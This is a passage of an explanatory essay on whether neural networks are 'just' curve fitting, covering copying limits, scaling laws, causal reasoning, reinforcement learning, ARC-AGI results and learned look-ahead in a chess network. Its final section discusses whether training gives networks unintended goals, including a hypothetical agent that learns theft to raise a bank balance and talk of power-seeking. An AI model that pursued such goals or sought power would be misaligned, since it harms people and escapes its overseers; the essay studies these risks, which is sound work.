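A state of fixed size also limits how much of the input a network can reproduce. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) studied the task of copying a random string. A random string of 300 letters contains about 1,410 bits of information. If a network's state can hold only 1,400 bits, the network can reproduce at most about one in a thousand of these strings, however many parameters it has. The parameters are the same for every string, so they can't store the one in the prompt.

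A transformer has no fixed limit of this kind, because it keeps the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. Jelassi and colleagues designed a two-layer transformer that copies a string by finding where the last few tokens it wrote appear in the original, then writing the token that comes next. When it has written "ka" of "karat", the last letter alone isn't enough to find its place, because "a" is followed by "r" once and by "t" once. The pair "ka" occurs only once, followed by "r". This mechanism is an induction head that matches several tokens instead of one.

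The method can go wrong only if the string contains the same group of n letters twice. In a random string of L letters, the probability of this is less than L²/26ⁿ. For 300 letters, this upper bound is about 20% with groups of four and 0.8% with groups of five. A small increase in n therefore allows much longer strings.

These results concern what the architectures can represent. In practice the memory limit may not matter, since a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has room for about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Jelassi and colleagues therefore trained transformers and Mamba networks with about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the Mamba networks. An LSTM with 40 million parameters, the largest they managed to train, never learned to copy strings of that length.

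They also trained networks on strings of up to 50 tokens until all of them copied such strings perfectly, then tested them on longer ones. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost at once, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually. One transformer, which encoded positions as in the theoretical design, copied strings of up to 1,000 tokens almost perfectly.

Jelassi and colleagues planted repeated groups of letters in the strings to test whether this transformer had learned the lookup method. Repeating groups of up to four letters made little difference, but accuracy dropped with groups of five or more, as we would expect from a network that matches about five letters at a time.

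A further experiment suggests that Mamba's difficulty is memory. The network had to find a given group of tokens in a string and report what came next. Mamba did badly on strings longer than those in its training when the group came after the string. It handled longer strings perfectly, and did better than some of the transformers, when the group came first, because it could then look for the group while reading and ignore the rest.

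The difference persists in language models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues gave models a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one person's number. When the list had 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Both came from families trained on the same text, and the Mamba models generally had lower loss than transformers of the same size. Allen-Zhu later found the same weakness at 8 billion parameters, where linear recurrent models that matched or beat transformers on standard tests were less reliable at finding a birth year in about 500 tokens of text.

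### What an architecture can represent and what training finds

If a proof shows that no setting of the parameters can do a task, no data or training method will make the network succeed. The proofs about parity and about copying with too small a state are of this kind. A proof that some setting works is much weaker evidence about a trained network, because training may not find that setting. Mamba's state had room for many of the strings it failed to copy, and a one-layer transformer of practical size can copy 500 tokens, but training did better with an architecture that made the solution easy.

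Allen-Zhu concludes that what a mechanism can express matters less than what training learns with it. The parity results qualify this, because Mamba scored zero when it could not represent the function and learned it once the wider range made that possible. But a network can also represent noisy sparse parity compactly, and that function is still hard to learn. Grazzi's training sequences started at three symbols, and the short sequences may have made the early stages of learning easier, though nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

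A new architecture can therefore help either by representing a function that the old one couldn't, or by making a function that the old one could represent easier for gradient descent to find. Tests on trained networks often can't distinguish the two cases, because a function that would require an impossibly large network or long training run looks the same as one that the architecture can't represent.

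### Lower curves and steeper curves

Architecture also affects scaling laws. Suppose the loss above its minimum is F/C^γ, where C is the amount of computation. A better architecture might reduce F, which lowers this excess by the same percentage at every scale, or increase γ, which makes the curve steeper.

If γ is 0.10, reducing F by 10% has the same effect as using about 2.9 times as much computation, for small and large models alike. The benefit of increasing γ from 0.10 to 0.12 grows with scale. If the two curves meet at some amount of computation, the steeper one reduces the computation needed tenfold where the shallower one would need a million times that amount, and a hundredfold where it would need a trillion times. Tests on small models therefore give a fair estimate of the benefit of changing F but can miss the benefit of changing γ.

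Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, describe the common view that architecture affects only F, and cite the theory of Sharma and Kaplan as one source of that view. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs. The LSTMs did as well on tokens early in the context but fell behind on later ones, where we would expect looking back through the text to help.

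*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures and found that the best one could change with scale. Two scaling curves that differ only by a constant factor can't cross, so some of these curves must have had different shapes.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared how much computation LSTMs and transformers needed to reach the same loss. At a loss of 3.4 above the assumed minimum, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer. At 2.5 above the minimum, it needed 29 times as much. By extending the curves, they estimate a ratio of about 77 at 2017 computing budgets, and 352 at 2023 budgets even if developers divided the latter as Kaplan recommended. By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had summarized the transformer's advantage as a single factor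 of about seven.

Most later improvements looked like changes in F. In a modern transformer, Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes made since 2017: the nonlinear function, the normalization, the encoding of positions and the learning rate schedule. The older version needed more computation, but its curve had nearly the same slope. Canon layers may belong in this group, since their saving in text showed no sign of shrinking with scale. However, nobody has fitted an exponent to that saving in these runs.

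The larger ratios are uncertain. The biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the biggest LSTM about 20 million, so the figure for 2023 comes from extending the lines far beyond the data. Researchers have also put much more effort into tuning transformers than LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope.

### Building in a symmetry

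The clearest changes in slope come from chemistry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained networks to predict the energy of a molecule and the force on each of its atoms. If we rotate a molecule, the energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, whereas the architecture of an equivariant network guarantees that rotating the input rotates the predicted forces.

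They compared an ordinary network with three that build in the symmetry and use increasingly detailed geometric information. The last two columns, calculated from the fitted exponents, show how much of the loss remains after an increase in computation.

| Network | Exponent for computation | Loss left after 10 times the computation | After 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.14 | 72% | 37% |
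| EGNN | 0.17 | 67% | 30% |
| GemNet-OC | 0.26 | 56% | 17% |
| eSEN | 0.40 | 40% | 6% |

These networks differ in more than symmetry, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. But the exponent also improved within a single design, eSEN, when the researchers used more detailed geometric features.

They also tried teaching the symmetry to the ordinary network by adding five randomly rotated copies of each molecule, with correctly rotated forces. The extra copies made training take six times as much computation but left the exponent for computation unchanged, so they did not steepen the curve as building the symmetry into the architecture had.

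This is hard to reconcile with the simplest theory of the exponents, in which they depend on the number of dimensions in the data. A molecule in this dataset has 27 atoms on average, so its positions involve about 81 numbers, and rotations account for three of them. If an exponent is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, going from 81 to 78 should raise it by about 4%, but the exponent for eSEN is nearly three times that of the ordinary network. The molecules may vary in far fewer than 81 ways, in which case removing three dimensions would raise the exponent more. Even then, all three equivariant networks have the same rotational symmetry built in, and the theory doesn't explain why their exponents differ.

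The result may not extend to language, where nobody knows of a symmetry as exact as rotation. Researchers in the field also dispute it. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh cite work by Brehmer and colleagues in which ordinary networks trained with rotated copies matched equivariant ones, given enough computation. The two studies used different tasks, and all of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's models fit on a single graphics processor.

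### Prediction and hindsight

A defender of the curve-fitting description can explain every case here by saying that someone added a useful basis function. This is fair, and regression theory has always treated the choice of functions as part of the problem. This approach has also led to firm predictions of failure. The parity proof, for example, is a result about a class of functions, much like the result that no polynomial follows a sine wave indefinitely.

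But describing training as curve fitting doesn't tell us which function is missing. Olsson and colleagues predicted the effect of smeared keys by working out what information a one-layer transformer has at each position, and Grazzi and colleagues predicted the effect of negative multipliers from what happens to a state after many updates. Someone who knew only that both networks are trained to minimize a loss on examples would have had no reason to try either change, and could have explained a failure as easily as a success.

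Regression theory does better when it includes the details of the architecture, as it does in the kernel regime. But the networks in these experiments learn features, and the best predictions about them came from following the computation step by step. Nobody has a comparable method for predicting the exponents. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured how much steeper each curve was, but they leave a theory of the slopes to future work.

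## Does the description still hold when systems act and learn from the results?

Olsson's transformers and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's molecule networks learned from data that people had already collected and that the networks could not affect. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, argues that such learning has a limit that no architecture can remove. In a 2018 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, he said that deep learning was stuck at the level of associations and that its achievements amounted to fitting a curve to data. He added that he was very impressed, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems.

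### Seeing and doing

Pearl's ladder of causation sorts questions into three levels. On the first, association, we ask what we can infer about one thing from seeing another, such as a disease from a symptom. On the second, intervention, we ask what would happen if we did something. On the third, we ask what would have happened if we had acted differently, given how things turned out. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* writes the first kind of answer as P(y | x), the probability of y when we see x, and uses do(x) in the second to show that we set x ourselves. For example, a storm is likely when we see a barometer fall, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one.

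Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1, equally often. In one model, X causes Y, which matches X 90% of the time. In the other, a hidden variable H causes both X and Y. X always equals H, and Y matches H 90% of the time. In both models, X and Y are both 0 in 45% of observations, both 1 in another 45%, and different in the remaining 10%.

| | Chance that Y = 1 when we see X = 1 | Chance that Y = 1 when we set X to 1 |
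|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 90% | 90% |
| A hidden cause determines both | 90% | 50% |

Setting X by hand in the second model breaks its link with H, while Y still follows H. A network that learns to predict Y from X learns the same function under both models, with the same lowest possible loss, 0.325. More parameters or more observations wouldn't distinguish the models, but a short experiment almost certainly would. If we set X to 1 twenty times, Y should be 1 about 18 times in the first model and about 10 times in the second. The second model would give 18 or more only about once in 5,000 such experiments.

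*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example. Countries that eat more chocolate per person tend to have more Nobel laureates per person, with a correlation of 0.79. In one of the paper's models, chocolate consumption raises the number of laureates directly. In another, an unobserved factor such as national wealth raises both. Both models fit the data reasonably well, but subsidizing chocolate would make sense only if the first were correct.

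Even experiments can leave questions on the third level open. Suppose X causes Y, we have just seen both at 1, and we want to know whether Y would have been 0 if X had been 0. If chance decides once whether Y copies X or reverses it, Y would certainly have been 0, because this time Y copied X. If chance decides separately for each value of X, Y would have been 0 with a probability of 90%. Every experiment that sets X gives the same results in both cases.

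Pearl's argument is sound, but it concerns the data rather than the network. A statistician with the same observations and no further assumptions would face the same limit. Pearl (2021), in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, therefore recommends combining "data fitting" with "data interpreting", in which people supply a model of how the data arose. When COVID-19 broke out, for example, the data were sparse and unreliable, and people had to interpret them quickly using existing models of epidemics. Pearl discussed the essay with the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, including whether causal reasoning is a special kind of inductive bias within machine learning or whether, as Pearl believes, machine learning is a supplement to causal inference.

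### Text that reports experiments

A language model's training data include the results of other people's experiments. Suppose its text contains many reports about the hidden-cause system, in which the token "1" follows "we saw X at 1, and Y was" 90% of the time and "we set X to 1, and Y was" 50% of the time. Minimizing the next-token loss fits both figures, as it fitted the chances of "mat" and "roof". The model has learned an association between words, but that association includes how often Y is 1 when someone intervenes to set X to 1.

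Pearl accepted this point in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), an interview with his co-author Mackenzie. He said he had to reconsider his proof because he hadn't allowed for training text that contains causal information. He had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by two riflemen would have lived if the first had not fired. After some prompting, it correctly explained that the second rifleman's shot would have killed him anyway. Pearl still thought ChatGPT had no causal model. He said it would need prompting from scratch on an inoculation problem with the same structure.

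In another interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, Pearl says that language models don't violate the ladder. They work from accounts that doctors and other authors have already interpreted, so some of their information comes from the higher levels. He proposes a test in which a system gets raw data about patients, smoking and cancer, and some experiments to run, but no access to internet articles. A model that has already read about smoking can't take this test fairly, so the variables would have to be invented.

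Zečević and colleagues describe such text as a loophole in the theorem behind the ladder. We can learn that temperature falls with altitude by measuring both in many places, or by reading it in an encyclopedia. They argue that language models only do the second, and are therefore "causal parrots" that recite causal facts. This would explain why the models are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, since text contains false statements too. But they also count a model as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right answer about an intervention, wherever the answer came from. That definition weakens their criticism, because a model that recites causal facts would then fail only on questions whose answers nobody has written down.

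*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* reports that models very often produce correct causal arguments, and that methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat earlier algorithms. But it studied the models' behaviour, and correct answers alone don't show whether a model is reasoning or reciting. Similarly, Nanda's network could match its training data either by memorising it or by using trigonometry.

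### What an adaptable agent must know

Some systems perform interventions themselves, so they don't depend on reports. Two theorems describe what such a system must have learned if it copes well with change.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough range of interventions must have learned a causal model of what produces its data. Their proof recovers this model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent bets on whether Y will be 0 or 1, and a correct bet pays the same either way. We tell it that we will force Y to 0 with probability q, and will otherwise set X to 1 and leave Y alone. If p is the chance that Y is 1 after we set X to 1, betting on 1 is better when (1 − q)p is above 0.5. If X causes Y, p is 0.9 and the best bet switches from 1 to 0 at about q = 0.44. If the hidden cause is responsible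 instead, p is 0.5 and betting on 1 is never better. We can therefore work out p without looking inside the agent, by raising q until its bet changes.

If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, this method recovers an approximate model that may miss weak causal links. The theorem assumes that the agent knows which intervention has taken place and that its decision doesn't affect the environment. It doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt agree with Pearl that if the training data don't determine the causal structure, no agent can learn it from them.

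Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents whose actions do change the environment. Their agent receives goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If an action leads to some outcome with probability P, we can recover P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

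For P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.14 when goals have 11 steps and 0.045 when they have 101. With 1,001 steps, the error is at most about 0.04 even for an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate.

The method gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp with unknown probability. The agent will press it 100 times and must choose whether to aim for the lamp lighting at most k times or more than k times. If the probability is 0.9, a good agent's choice changes near k = 90. Goals that end after one action aren't enough. Richens and colleagues constructed an agent that is optimal for all such goals whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities can't be inferred from its choices.

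They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly as 1/√n. The theorem covers only environments the agent can observe fully, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden ones. An agent may encode a model without using it to plan. Adapting to interventions on X requires knowing whether X causes Y when both change at the same moment, but pursuing many goals in one environment doesn't.

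These results show that if a fitted network reliably achieves many multi-step goals, its behaviour contains a model of what its actions do. We therefore can't conclude that a network lacks such a model just because engineers fitted it. Whether a particular network is that reliable is a separate question. Vafa's transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly, yet researchers could not recover the law of gravity from its outputs.

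### Fitting a model to its own outputs

In supervised training, somebody supplies the desired output y for each input x. Each step moves the parameters along

∇ log p(y | x)

the direction that makes y more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the output, and a program or a person gives it a reward r. The aim is the highest average reward, which is the sum of p(y | x) × r(y) over all possible outputs. Since the gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, the direction of improvement is

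the average of r(y) ∇ log p(y | x) over outputs y drawn from the model

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each training step is the same as supervised training on the model's own correct answers, so the curve-fitting description is literally true of each step. But the next batch of data comes from the updated model, so there is no fixed set of points for the curve to fit.

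The difference matters most when success is rare. Suppose a single number z determines the chance of a right answer, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), as in logistic regression. The table shows the average slope with respect to z, which measures how strongly training pushes the model towards the right answer.

| Chance of a right answer | Slope when someone supplies the answer | Slope when the model must find it |
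|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Training on a supplied answer changes the model most when the model was very unlikely to give that answer. Reinforcement learning has almost no effect in that case, because the model almost never produces the answer that would earn the reward.

### From a table to a network

In *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, Davis describes reinforcement learning on Atari video games as an old method with one part replaced. That method, Q-learning, estimates Q(s, a), the future score expected after taking action a in state s. It stores the estimates in a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one. After each action, it corrects the table according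 to what happened.

As Davis points out, a table is impractical for a game like Pong, where the state includes the positions of both paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. Dividing each of these six numbers into 100 bins would give a trillion rows, nearly all of which the program would never visit. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network that took the screen's pixels as input. The network could apply what it had learned in one state to similar states it had never encountered.

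The network learns by regression, but the method has to construct the desired outputs. The usual target for Q(s, a) is

reward + γ × (the highest Q in the next state)

where γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. If the reward is 0, γ is 0.9 and the best estimate for the next state is 10, the target is 9. If the current estimate is 5, training raises it. But the 10 is itself an output of the network, so the target moves as the network learns. The network's choice of actions also determines which states it learns about.

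Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning is at "level one and three-fourths" of his ladder. It trains on interventions, but he said that a program that has tried two chess moves can't infer anything from them about a third. That is true of a program that stores a separate value for each move in a table, but a network gives an estimate for every move, tried or not, and the quality of the estimate depends on the network's inductive bias. His other objection is harder to answer. If action A raises the score by 10 and action B also raises it by 10, doing both might raise it by 20, by 10 or not at all. A network will predict some figure, but testing each action separately doesn't determine which figure is right.

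### When the learner chooses its data

A commenter on Davis's essay argued that the function-approximation view mostly stops being useful with methods such as active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled, or reinforcement learning from another AI's feedback. The commenter conceded that the network itself might not do these things, and listed the other parts of a system, including the training code, the environment, and the software that gives a finished model access to tools such as a calculator or internet search.

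Suppose numbers between 0 and 1 are labeled 0 below some unknown point and 1 above it. With randomly chosen examples, we need about 2,000 to narrow the location of that point to an interval of length 0.001 on average. If we can choose each example, we can test the middle of the remaining interval every time, and ten examples are enough. Both methods fit the same one-parameter function, so we can't tell from its form which method needs 2,000 examples.

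Choosing examples also helps with noisy sparse parity, which is hard for networks to learn from random data. Another commenter noted that a learner could flip one input bit at a time and see whether the output changes. With 1,000 bits and no noise, 1,001 examples would identify all the bits that matter, and a little noise would only mean repeating each comparison a few times. Flipping a bit is an intervention, like setting X by hand. A passive learner can't make these comparisons because its data never isolate one bit.

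### New abilities or better odds

Much of language models' recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training gives a model new reasoning abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. They compared models trained this way with their base models using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct.

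A hypothetical example with two problems shows why k matters. The base model solves the first problem in 50% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, the model solves the first in 95% of attempts and never solves the second.

| | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 47.5% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images, in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

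Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Passing all of a program's tests by luck is nearly impossible. The researchers also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable school mathematics problems, and found that the base model had given valid reasoning at least once on 24 of 25 problems and the trained model on 23 of 25. Distillation, which is supervised training on a stronger model's answers, did extend the range of problems a model could solve. This fits the slopes in the earlier table, because a stronger model can supply answers that the student would hardly ever find.

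*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do if the training follows a curriculum. A simple calculation shows how a curriculum might do this. Suppose a problem needs five steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts, so training on that problem would almost never produce a reward. If the model first trains on single steps, which it can already sometimes do, and gets each right 90% of the time, it solves the whole problem 59% of the time.

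The disagreement depends partly on how many attempts a model gets. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that an astronomical number of attempts would include a correct solution even if the tokens were random, so they rely on numbers that are practical to run. Their results concern the training methods and model sizes of early 2025. They don't claim that reinforcement learning can never add abilities. They note that game-playing programs have used it to discover new strategies, and suggest that language models may need more training and longer interaction with an environment to do the same.

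### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, holds that a fitted network only interpolates along the curved surface on which its training examples lie. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new, so each puzzle has its own rule.

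Language models did badly on these puzzles for years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 with six attempts at each puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports that by 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% for about $0.50 per puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static grids with small interactive games that come without instructions, so a system has to act to discover the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation reported these best scores in 2026:

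| Month | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The September figure comes from the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The foundation treats this harness as the fair basis for comparing companies' models. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

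These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that systems built on fitted networks can't handle unfamiliar tasks. They are weaker evidence against Chollet's narrower claim about the networks themselves. Developers may have trained on similar games, which would bring the test closer to the training data. The systems also do more than evaluate a fitted function once. After o3's result, Chollet accepted that the system could adapt to new tasks and suggested that it used the network to guide a search through possible solutions.

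### Dividing the credit with search

Suppose a network proposes the right rule for a puzzle 1% of the time, and a program can recognize the right rule by checking it against the examples. With 256 proposals, the system succeeds 92% of the time. Search accounts for the rise from 1% to 92%, but it would be useless without the network, because a 10 by 10 grid with ten colours can be filled in 10¹⁰⁰ ways and random proposals would almost never succeed. Since the two contributions multiply, dividing the credit between them by percentage means little.

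We can still measure how much the model and the system around it each add by changing one and keeping the other fixed. With the same o3 model, extra attempts removed about half of the errors, using about 172 times the computation. Changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points without changing its parameters. When different models run on the Standard harness, the outside software is the same, so any gain comes from the model. But that gain includes any searching the model does in its written reasoning, which reinforcement learning may have taught it.

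The boundary can also move during training. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, searched through possible continuations using two fitted functions, one to suggest moves and another to estimate who would win. In the design that Davis describes, training adjusts the first function towards the moves that the search selected, and the second towards the final results of games the program played against itself. A move that once took a long search to find can become the one that the first function ranks highest. The training step is ordinary regression, but search and play produce the data that it fits.

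## What does the description imply about goals and safety?

AlphaGo's designers chose its goal, winning at Go, and built a search that uses fitted functions to pursue it. Some researchers worry that training could also give a network a goal that nobody chose. In *"Deep Learning" Is Function Approximation*, Davis (2024) uses the curve-fitting description to argue that this worry is often misconceived. He calls neural networks "multi-layer parameterized graphical function approximators" throughout, because he thinks the word "training" suggests a wild animal that might turn on its owner.

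### A fitted line has no goal

Davis's basic example is a line fitted by least squares. Squared error determines which line we choose, but the line itself contains no representation of squared error. Suppose we add a fourth point, (4, 10), to the three points we fitted by hand. The best value of w changes from 23/14 to 63/30 = 2.1, which would give 8.4 at x = 4. The line we already fitted still gives 6.57, because only running the fitting procedure again would change w to reduce the error.

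Davis finds it equally odd to expect a network to contain its loss function as a goal. A loss formula also means nothing until someone specifies the data, since a squared error has to be the error of something. He sums up his view as "the model is the dataset" and cites a saying among engineers that anyone surprised by a network hasn't looked closely enough at its training data.

He doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He imagines a system that uses a fitted function to predict how actions will affect a bank balance, then searches for actions that increase it. If the search turns up a theft that increases the balance, training on that result will lead to more theft. The designers should expect the network to generalize this way, and their mistake was to measure only money.

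Davis therefore guesses that a dangerous agent is more likely to be built deliberately out of fitted components than to arise unnoticed inside one of them, though he can't rule out the second. The distinction matters for regulation because inspectors could look for a deliberately built agent in a system's design, but finding an accidental one would require understanding the trained network.

### Where Davis and Yudkowsky agree

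The essay criticizes a passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless people solve problems they are far from solving. Yudkowsky writes that training an AI on an exact loss function doesn't make it represent that function internally and keep pursuing it in new circumstances. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness without making them explicitly pursue it.

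Both writers therefore deny that training gives a network its loss function as a goal. Yudkowsky considers this bad news because it means engineers can't give an AI the right goal just by choosing the right loss. Davis asks why anyone would want a network to contain its loss function.

One commenter on the essay answered that the two writers use "loss function" differently. Davis means a general formula, such as mean squared error. The commenter took Yudkowsky to mean the formula with the training data filled in, like L(w) for the three points. If the data include people's ratings of good and bad outcomes, this second kind of loss contains information about what people value, which is an obvious reason to want a network to learn it.

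Another commenter pointed out that a network with the lowest possible loss behaves as if it were trying to minimise that loss, whether or not anything inside it represents the loss. But this is guaranteed only on the training data. On other inputs, which are the subject of Yudkowsky's passage, the network's behaviour depends on its inductive bias.

The same commenter compared Davis's position with researcher Alex Turner's, which describes reward as a chisel that shapes a network rather than as the network's goal. Suppose a drug would earn an agent a high reward, but the agent never took it during training. On Turner's view, we shouldn't particularly expect the agent to want the drug later, even if it could predict the reward.

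### What the word "function" leaves open

A program that plans is also a function, from situations to actions. The writer Gwern accused the essay of the "just" fallacy, since a description that applies to everything can't show that a network lacks anything in particular. He argued that a fitted object could represent error minimization. Networks that learn from their prompts are an example. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which networks learned to perform regression on examples in the prompt.

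Suppose we train a network on many small datasets, each from a different noisy line through the origin. The prompt contains the points and a new x, and the network has to predict y. If the slopes vary widely, the best answer for the three points at x = 4 is close to 6.57. Adding (4, 10) to the prompt raises it to about 8.4. A network that answers well therefore reduces squared error on new data with its parameters fixed, which the fitted line couldn't do. But it minimizes the error on the points in its prompt, which differs from the loss engineers used to train it.

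Gwern's charge resembles Millière and Buckner's Redescription Fallacy. Davis doesn't claim that a fitted function can't plan, and he says that "function" is too general a word to support such a claim. He offers a guess about what is likely, so the fallacy applies less to him than to readers who treat his essay as a proof. But the description isn't evidence for his guess. As another commenter noted, arguments for expecting goal-directed AI make just as much sense if we replace "AI" with Davis's long name for it.

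In a different reply, a commenter said that "function approximator" leaves out how the function is computed, and suggested "approximative function calculator" instead. The commenter gave the example of chess, where looking ahead is so useful that a search for accurate calculators might well find one that itself searches through possible moves. The reply was partly an answer to a joke in the essay, which compares people who expect agents inside networks to people who insist that a car's wheels must be made of little cars.

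The commenter who raised noisy sparse parity in the dispute over simplicity also concluded that, without a measure of simplicity that predicts what training finds, nobody can use the theory to rule out dangerous behaviour in advance. We could only say after a catastrophe that power-seeking must have been simpler.

Davis later reviewed his own essay and conceded that its rhetorical device hadn't worked for all readers. He rejected the idea that mathematics can't hurt anyone. He wrote that he was arguing against the picture of training as summoning a little animal, and that he wanted people to think about how a model's outputs interpolate its training data. This is hard to do for unfamiliar inputs, where functions that fit the same data exactly can give different outputs.

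### Look-ahead in a chess network

Experiments can partly test whether a fitted function can plan ahead. Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines a network with a search. They used the network without the search. It is a transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each square of the board as a token and rates every legal move in a single pass.

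The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles, discarded those that a weaker network could solve, and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved. Each puzzle has only one winning first move. They then looked for signs of the third move, which the player makes after the opponent's reply.

In one test, the researchers altered the board slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that changed Leela's answer but barely affected the weaker network. They then copied the internal values for a single square from the altered run into the original run. In the tenth layer, copying the values for the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the right first move by an amount that would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the next most influential square had a much smaller average effect, equivalent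 to a drop from 50% to 37%.

They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In over 10% of the puzzles, setting that one attention weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A small probe could read the third move's landing square from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

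Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this work and found information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead, and evidence that it considers several lines of play. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* offers another interpretation, which the experiments don't rule out, that the network recognizes complicated patterns spanning several moves. Jenner and colleagues don't know exactly how the look-ahead works, and they chose puzzles where it was most likely to appear.

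Under either interpretation, the result supports the commenter who asked how the function is computed. Engineers used ordinary supervised learning to train this network to predict, for each position, what share of its attempts an earlier program's search had given to each move. The targets didn't include the continuations that the search had examined. The network still came to represent future moves and use them, and we couldn't learn this from a description of the data and the loss.

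The result is weaker evidence about where dangerous agents would come from. The training data came from a search that people had deliberately built, much as in Davis's scenario. Looking a few moves ahead in chess is also far from having a goal that persists in other settings.

### When the network discards the right move

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked whether Leela's network always uses what its look-ahead finds. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output was a different move. The network solved 23,601 puzzles that met the same difficulty criteria.

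The look-ahead seemed to work normally in the failed puzzles. The winning move usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favoured safe play, which is sensible in most games. To test this, they shifted the network's internal values so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 72% of the failed puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but also to fail 129 it had previously solved.

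To check whether badly chosen training targets had caused the failures, the researchers ran these puzzles through the search that produces Leela's targets. On average, 93% of the search's attempts went to the winning move. The puzzle positions had probably never occurred in training, but if they had, the target would have been the right move. Looking ahead and playing safe both came from fitting the same kind of data, and nothing in the targets determined which tendency would prevail in an unfamiliar position.

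The network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning. In 97% of the failed puzzles, this estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move the network chose. The network therefore wasn't choosing moves to maximize this estimate, let alone to minimize its training loss. This agrees with the point that Davis and Yudkowsky share, and with Yudkowsky's further claim that good results in training don't guarantee the intended behaviour elsewhere.

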